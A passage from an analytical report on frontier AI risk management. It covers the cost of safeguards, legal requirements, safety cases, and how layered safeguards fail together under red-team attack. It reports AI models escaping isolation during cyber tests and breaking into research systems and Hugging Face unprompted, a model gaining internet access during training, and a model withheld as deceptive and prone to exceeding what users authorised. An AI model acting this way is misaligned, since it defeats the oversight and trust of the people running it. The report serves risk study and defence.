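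As models improve, fewer tests can show that they fall below the threshold, so a developer that follows the rule will eventually apply the same safeguards to every new model. More testing against that threshold then cannot change the decision. The developer would do better to test whether the safeguards work, or whether the model is approaching the next threshold.

### What the safeguards cost

A study of whether a safeguard is needed cannot be worth more than the safeguard costs, so the figures below indicate where better risk estimates might be worth paying for. Safeguards on a model's outputs have become much cheaper, but pausing development is still expensive.

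| Measure | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters, first version (2025) | 23.7% more computing to run the model, and refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Anthropic's filters, later version (January 2026) | About 1% more computing, and 0.05% of traffic refused |
| OpenAI's monitoring of models in research (August 2026) | About 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models |
| OpenAI's pause in training models meant for release (August 2026) | Two weeks |
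| OpenAI's halt after a security incident (September 2026) | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Planned release cancelled |

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content using a written list of what is and is not allowed. In Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

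For a developer that spends $1bn a year on running a model, the first version would have added $237m to the bill and the later one about $10m. The developer must also count the harm from blocking legitimate requests. On 100 million requests a day, the first version would have added 380,000 refusals, while the later one would refuse 50,000. If nearly all of these requests were legitimate and each refusal cost the developer or its users 10 cents, the yearly cost would have fallen from about $14m to under $2m. Biologists may lose more than the average user, because their ordinary work is most likely to resemble the forbidden kind. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the company's aggressive biological filtering among the steps it had taken for safety, and adds that those steps came at substantial cost.

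Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing used to run the monitored models. The overhead varies between training and evaluation workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the figure as a fifth of a computing cluster dedicated to monitoring, which overstates the share. If only half of a cluster's work were monitored, the extra computing would be 10% of the cluster's original load. Even if all of it were monitored, monitoring would take up a sixth of the new total.

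OpenAI also expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is a false alarm. This is the "cannot rule out" rule with a time limit, and it makes sense if briefly stopping one task does little harm compared with letting an attack continue.

Pausing a whole training programme costs far more. OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July 2026. During internal tests of cyber ability, with some safeguards reduced, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

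OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models meant for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it collected evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. According to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026), Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time.

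A second halt came after a model in training found a gap in the network controls on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about its alignment, not because it had crossed a capability threshold. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it has not lost everything it spent. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement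 that safety incidents played no part in the decision.

How much a developer should value a better risk estimate depends on whether the safeguard is a filter or a pause. For example, a hypothetical developer thinks its next step has a 10% chance of causing $1bn of damage. It can prevent the damage with a filter that costs $10m. If no filter would work, it can prevent the damage with a pause that costs $200m.

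| Available safeguard | Best choice without a study | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| $10m filter | Use it | $9m |
| $200m pause | Continue without it | $80m |

If the filter is available, the developer can act at once and give up at most $9m by not investigating. If the pause is the only option, the developer should be willing to pay for a serious study, as long as it is quick. OpenAI's small training runs in August were such a study, although the company also bore the cost of waiting for the results.

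### What the law asks for

The rules that now apply to frontier developers say more about documenting risk than about calculating it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a probabilistic model. Developers that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art methods to model how each serious risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be quantitative, partly quantitative or qualitative, so in principle either a range of percentages or a label such as "moderate" is acceptable. Developers must also define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

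California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1bn in property damage. The incident must happen through one of the listed routes, such as help with weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and explain how they assess them. The law does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. A $10bn failure at the operator's facility would be large enough, but the definition leaves open whether a 0.01% yearly chance of one would count.

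New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have forced developers to make some judgement about the risk itself. The final law follows California's more closely. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lets them choose how to assess risk. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

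OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European requirements, shows that these laws need not change a developer's method much. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Where practicable, it expresses these estimates as three tiers, which describe what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers use almost the same words as the High and Critical thresholds in the earlier framework.

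The new framework does lower the threshold for harm, from hundreds of billions of dollars in the *Preparedness Framework* to 50 deaths or $1bn. OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Those conditions could work like the signposts in an adaptive plan. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in the United States, also based on capabilities.

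### Safety cases and layers of protection

Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to add a safeguard, but not to show that the safeguard is good enough. Safety-critical industries have long used **safety cases** for this (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to have AI developers make such arguments.

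If p is 1% and the operator buys the safeguard, a 0.2% yearly chance of failure remains. A threshold rule is satisfied once the safeguard is in place, but a safety case must show that 0.2% is acceptable or that the true figure is lower. It can use a full probabilistic model, a physical argument that rules out the worst outcomes, or both.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI models gain unexpected abilities and are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, each with a veto. The Indian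 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deploying models, inside or outside the company.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the Hugging Face incident had shown that developers should not rely on isolation alone. It set out a broader approach with four layers of protection, which help most when they do not fail for the same reason. OpenAI now depends most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own training and on controls built into the product. It requires a safety review before the model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

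Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can control the pace of AI development. He considers a scheme in which outside auditors must find a developer's safety argument convincing before it can deploy a model. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling argument that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements without a principled basis while under pressure to let development continue, and they could approve dangerous models.

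He also objects that a check before deployment may come too late. For instance, thieves could steal a developer's research even if the developer never released a dangerous model. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this because they apply during training. But a review by the company's own managers is a weaker check than the one Westover had in mind, and his main objection applies to both checks. If no argument about a dangerous model can be convincing, a strict reviewer would have to stop the work every time.

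### Setting limits on risk itself

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that developers should also decide how much risk is acceptable. A limit on risk would apply directly to the harm people care about, and could account for the number of attackers and the strength of society's defences. It would also be closer to practice in other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that an international guide for safety standards defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people, and warns that emerging AI practices may undermine established ways of managing risk.

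A limit on risk can also give "cannot rule out" a definite meaning. Suppose a regulator accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of a particular catastrophe. Analysts estimate that if a model has the dangerous ability, there is a 20% chance that someone will seriously misuse it in a year and a 10% chance that the misuse will cause the catastrophe, which makes the yearly risk 2%. The developer could release the model without safeguards if there were less than a 5% chance that it had the ability, since 5% of 2% is 0.1%. If the model certainly had the ability, the safeguards would have to remove at least 95% of the risk.

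The 2% is a guess. If it could be ten times too high or too low, the chance below which the developer can treat the ability as ruled out could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. A developer that wanted to release a model could choose an estimate that allowed it. The quantitative models of AI risk published so far have not been validated well enough to prevent this.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accepted that risk estimates were not yet reliable enough to be the direct basis for decisions about safeguards. They recommended using limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds. If estimates became more reliable, decisions could depend more directly on the limits. They thought regulators would ultimately have the most legitimacy to set them.

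Recent practice has moved only partly in this direction. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on published reports about overall risk. Critics cited by thezvi object that the policy also abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. METR reviewed one of the risk reports and agreed that the risk was low, but questioned the method behind that conclusion.

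OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared limits that are even further from an estimate of harm. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

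## How does the method of estimation change the safeguards that get built?

A capability threshold specifies when a developer should add safeguards, but usually not which ones to buy. The decision methods can lead to different choices even with the same budget and evidence.

Suppose the developer of an AI service has a safety budget of $10m a year, enough for one of four measures. Catastrophic misuse of the service would cost $10bn. The developer believes there is an 80% chance that the yearly probability of such misuse, p, is 0.01% and a 20% chance that it is 1%, as the operator believed about its facility. The service also makes everyday errors and suffers ordinary fraud. All the figures are invented.

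| Measure | Everyday harm avoided per year | Cut in expected catastrophic loss | Total saving if p is 0.01% | Total saving if p is 1% | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair common errors | $12m | None | $12m | $12m | $12m |
| Check users' identities | $10m | 40% | $10.4m | $50m | $18.32m |
| Filter dangerous requests | None | 80% | $0.8m | $80m | $16.64m |
| Release in stages, and stop at agreed warning signs | $2m | 70% | $2.7m | $72m | $16.56m |

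A planner who uses mean values prepares for the average attacker. If attackers give up after three days on average and the existing safeguards take four days to defeat, the average attacker fails. The planner therefore counts no catastrophic loss, compares only the everyday savings and pays for repairs. This leaves out the few attackers who persist for weeks and cause all the catastrophic risk, just as the dike planner who used the mean left out the 8.94 m surge. A planner who averaged p itself would avoid this mistake.

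With a full probabilistic model, the planner can trace each kind of harm back to the step where spending prevents the most harm. Here that step is opening an account, because identity checks stop fraudsters and some of the people seeking help with weapons.

A planner using distributionally robust optimisation buys the filter if the ambiguity set allows more than a 24.2% chance that p is 1%. A planner who rejects probabilities and minimises the largest regret chooses staged release.

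| Method | Measure chosen | Average saving given up per year | Largest possible regret per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-value decision | Repairs | $6.32m | $68m |
| Full probabilistic model | Identity checks | $0 | $30m |
| DRO, allowing up to a 30% chance that p is 1% | Filter | $1.68m | $11.2m |
| Minimax regret | Staged release | $1.76m | $9.3m |

The two cautious methods cost less than $2m a year on average and cut the largest regret by more than 60% compared with the full model's choice. The methods can also lead to the same choice. If repairs saved $100m a year, planners using any of the methods would fund them, except perhaps a DRO planner with a much more pessimistic set. Even that planner would fund repairs as long as p could not exceed 1%.

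Staged release may also limit harms that nobody has listed, an advantage the table leaves out. Suppose the service could cause such a harm, with an expected loss of $50m a year. A filter trained on known kinds of misuse might do nothing about it, but a developer that had opened the service to few users, and could close it again, might still avoid much of the loss. People who distrust their list of possible futures therefore tend to prefer reversible measures.

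### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, and the benefit depends on how their failures overlap. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* advised "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example with ten protections that each fail a tenth of the time. If their failures really are independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times.

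Now suppose that the AI service has three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks.

| What the developer knows or assumes | Share of attacks that pass all three layers |
|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| A tenth of each layer's misses share a common cause | 1% + 0.09³ = about 1.1% |
| Each layer misses 10%, with nothing known about overlap | Up to 10% |

In the middle row, 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share, so they always get through. Each layer also misses another 9% because of weaknesses specific to it. In the last row, the same 10% of attacks might defeat every layer. A DRO planner who knew only the three miss rates would have to allow for that, and would value three layers no more highly than one. Adding seven more such layers would leave the upper bound on successful attacks at 10%.

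Errors in the individual miss rates matter much less than overlooking a common cause of failure. If each of the three layers independently missed 11% of attacks instead of 10%, the share getting through would rise only from 0.1% to 0.13%. If each layer still missed 10%, but a tenth of those misses had a cause common to all three, the share would rise to about 1.1%.

Testing the overlap can also take fewer attacks. A developer needs about 3,500 test attacks to estimate a 10% miss rate to within one percentage point. By the rule of three, 300 attacks on the complete stack with none getting through would be enough to reject the 1.1% figure with 95% confidence. If misses were independent, the chance of none getting through would be 74%. The test attacks must resemble real ones, and making them realistic is harder than running 300 of them.

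Knowing about the overlap changes what the developer should fix. Suppose attacks would cause an expected loss of $1bn a year if nothing stopped them. With the safeguards in place and the common cause present, about $10.7m of that remains. Halving the 9% of attacks that one layer misses independently of the common cause would save about $0.4m a year, while halving the failures due to the common cause would save $5m.

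### Evidence from AI safeguards and nuclear plants

Recent tests suggest that AI safeguards of the same kind overlap far more than in this example. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Each judge therefore missed about half of the actions the other missed.

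Pairing a judge with a set of fixed rules worked better than pairing it with another judge. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also took each possible set of three judges from a group of four and added either the rules or the remaining judge. When referrals to a human counted as misses, the rules caught 86 cases across the four sets that the three judges had let through, and the fourth judge caught 22. When referrals counted as catches, the rules caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21.

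A layer's individual accuracy was a poor guide to its value. Yang added rules for cloud computing that cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A developer that ranked improvements by accuracy alone would still have chosen these rules.

The sample was too small to establish that rules and AI judges fail independently. It also included no attacks adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 53% of one set of unfamiliar cases.

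In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used adaptive attacks on seven safeguards around older open models. For six of the safeguards, multiplying their separate failure rates predicts that about 14% of attacks would succeed against the combination. Counting the harmful requests on which all six failed separately raises the estimate to 47%. When the researchers attacked the six together, 57% of attacks succeeded. Testing the layers one at a time made the combination look safer than it was, even after allowing for overlap between the requests that defeated them.

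It is less clear why safeguards fail together. Some harmful requests are easier to get past any defence, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this explained much of the overlap in failures. Yang could not tell whether failures overlapped because of this shared difficulty or because the safeguards shared mechanisms. If difficulty is the main cause, adding a different type of safeguard may help less than expected.

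Failures may also have shared origins. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the versions failed in the same ways. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If a developer uses related AI models to write, review and attack code, those models may be even less independent than the separate human teams that Butler and Finelli discussed.

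The nuclear industry has measured such overlaps for decades. The NRC, the American regulator, reports that when a plant has deficiencies, an increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the resulting risk. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, use operating records from 2006 to 2020 to estimate how often similar reactor parts fail together. But only five of the plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps of one emergency type, and no shared failures of those pumps occurred in the 15 years. The estimates for them are therefore almost the same as the priors, and Ma and Kvarfordt suggest that analysts could use figures pooled from other equipment.

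### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

A miss rate alone does not say how much harm a safeguard prevents, because a determined attacker can keep trying. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards and converting that time into a yearly risk. Their method has five steps:

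1. Experts write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need.
2. A red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils over time.
3. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans, which a separate test measures.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would cause.
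5. The developer combines these figures to compare the risk with the safeguarded model against the risk with no model at all.

The yearly risk in each case is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how long attackers persist, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages the chance of success over how long attackers persist. Safeguards lower p(t) because attackers make no progress toward success while evading them.

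Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each lasting six months, and a success causes $10bn of damage. Each attempt has a 0.001% chance of success without AI and a 0.1% chance with an unprotected model. The yearly risk is then $1m without AI and $100m with the model, which matches the two accounts of p in the running example.

Suppose the red team finds that an attacker must spend two months evading safeguards for every month of useful work. Six months of effort would then achieve only what two months would with the unprotected model.

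| How the chance of success grows with time | Yearly risk with safeguards | Increase over having no AI |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to time | $33m | $32m |
| In proportion to the square of time | $11m | $10m |

The estimated risk from the same red-team result varies threefold, depending on a curve the red team does not measure. Attackers' patience matters just as much. If they were willing to persist for 18 months instead of six, the safeguards would only delay them, and the risk would return to $100m.

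The estimates rise in proportion to the number of attempts and the damage per success. If the actual number of attempts were 100 a year, both figures in the middle column would be ten times higher. These factors affect both filters equally, so red-team results can help a developer choose between them, but those results alone cannot show that either filter keeps the risk below a set limit. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They do not treat all its assumptions as true, but argue that a developer can make them cautious.

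The paper also describes how a developer can do more modelling to get a less cautious estimate. The simple estimate lets red-team members tackle requests in any order, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's and so overstates the risk. A developer could work out the order an attacker would need, but this would take more research and is worth doing only if the simple estimate exceeds the limit.

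Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for frontier AI more broadly because developers tend to write them after building the system. In other industries, engineers develop the case alongside the design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft is considered safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because its test flights did not crash. A developer who writes the case at the end can use it to justify existing filters, but by then it is too late to remove dangerous material from the training data. Feakins and colleagues warn that this may produce "paper safety", a document used to approve decisions already made.

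### Safeguards that produce data

Some safeguards also improve the estimates used to choose later ones. Clymer and colleagues want red-team testing to continue after release, with rewards for outsiders who report ways past the safeguards. The developer would update its risk estimate as reports arrive, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate crosses the limit.

Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this response. To test whether that is fast enough, they simulated a deployment in which someone discovers a method that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. A month would be much too long for an attack that takes only days, and they leave that problem open.

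The value of data can reverse the earlier ranking of the four measures. In its first year, staged release saves $1.76m less on average than identity checks. Suppose that during that year it reveals which value of p is right, and that the other measures would not. The developer could then pay for repairs if p is 0.01% and the filter if p is 1%, saving an average of $25.6m a year. That is $7.28m a year more than identity checks save, so the developer would recover the first year's shortfall within three months. A full probabilistic model covering both years would therefore also rank staged release first.

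Real releases are less informative. A developer that opens a model only to trusted customers learns a lot about everyday errors but little about people who want to build weapons. If a filter blocks a request and the developer keeps no record, nobody finds out whether the request was part of a serious attempt. Logging blocked requests and having experts review a sample would make the filter more useful for the next decision, but it would also raise costs and reduce users' privacy.

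### Limiting the damage after prevention fails

Other measures reduce the harm from attacks that get through. If the three layers leave $10.7m of expected loss a year, a response plan that halves the damage from each successful attack saves about $5.4m. If the layers overlap completely and $100m remains, it saves $50m. The plan saves the most when the developer has overestimated its layers, so it makes sense for a developer who cannot measure the overlap.

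Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens after it fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their plans were met.

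Such conditions are difficult to set. If they trigger false alarms, people stop taking them seriously and press for looser ones. If they are too loose, harm builds up unnoticed. Companies also have little incentive to pay for preparations that mostly benefit others. Mengesha accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. A response plan can restore a damaged power grid, but it cannot help after a disaster that nobody survives.

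### Precaution on a fixed budget

Critics of precaution object that guarding against everything takes money away from the risks that matter most. Suppose the AI service faces five dangers. Catastrophic misuse has an expected loss of $20.8m a year, and the other four have expected losses of $2m each. The developer cannot rule out a disaster from any of them, so it divides its $10m safeguard budget equally. Suppose also that spending the full $10m on one danger would cut its expected loss by 80%, and that smaller amounts have a proportional effect. The equal split then cuts each expected loss by 16%, which saves $4.6m a year in total. Spending the whole budget on misuse would save $16.64m a year.

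Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment gives an example of wasteful layering. One of their seven safeguards, an AI model that screens requests and answers, cut the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3% by itself. Adding the other six lowered it only to 2%, but raised the share of harmless requests that went unanswered from 26% to 83%, which made the service nearly unusable.

The screening model did worse against a second kind of attack, letting 19% succeed, so relying on it alone would also have been risky. Better evidence about which safeguards stop the attacks that the screening model misses would have been more useful than a rule to use every layer or a rule to use only the best one.

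A robust method need not spread money evenly. The equal split came from considering each danger separately and treating every pessimistic account as a reason to spend. A DRO planner can consider all five dangers together and decide how many of the pessimistic accounts could plausibly be right at once. If only one or two could be, the planner can compare the damage from each combination and concentrate the budget where it prevents the most damage.

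Concentrating the budget requires some confidence in the ranking. In the example, the equal split would do better if one of the smaller dangers had an expected loss above about $77m a year, nearly 40 times the developer's estimate. Rough estimates are enough if errors that large are implausible. Such errors may be plausible for dangers that nobody has studied, because an estimate may then be low mainly because of a lack of research. Spreading the money also makes more sense if the first few dollars spent on each danger do most of the good, or if one measure, such as a tested way to shut the service down, reduces several dangers.
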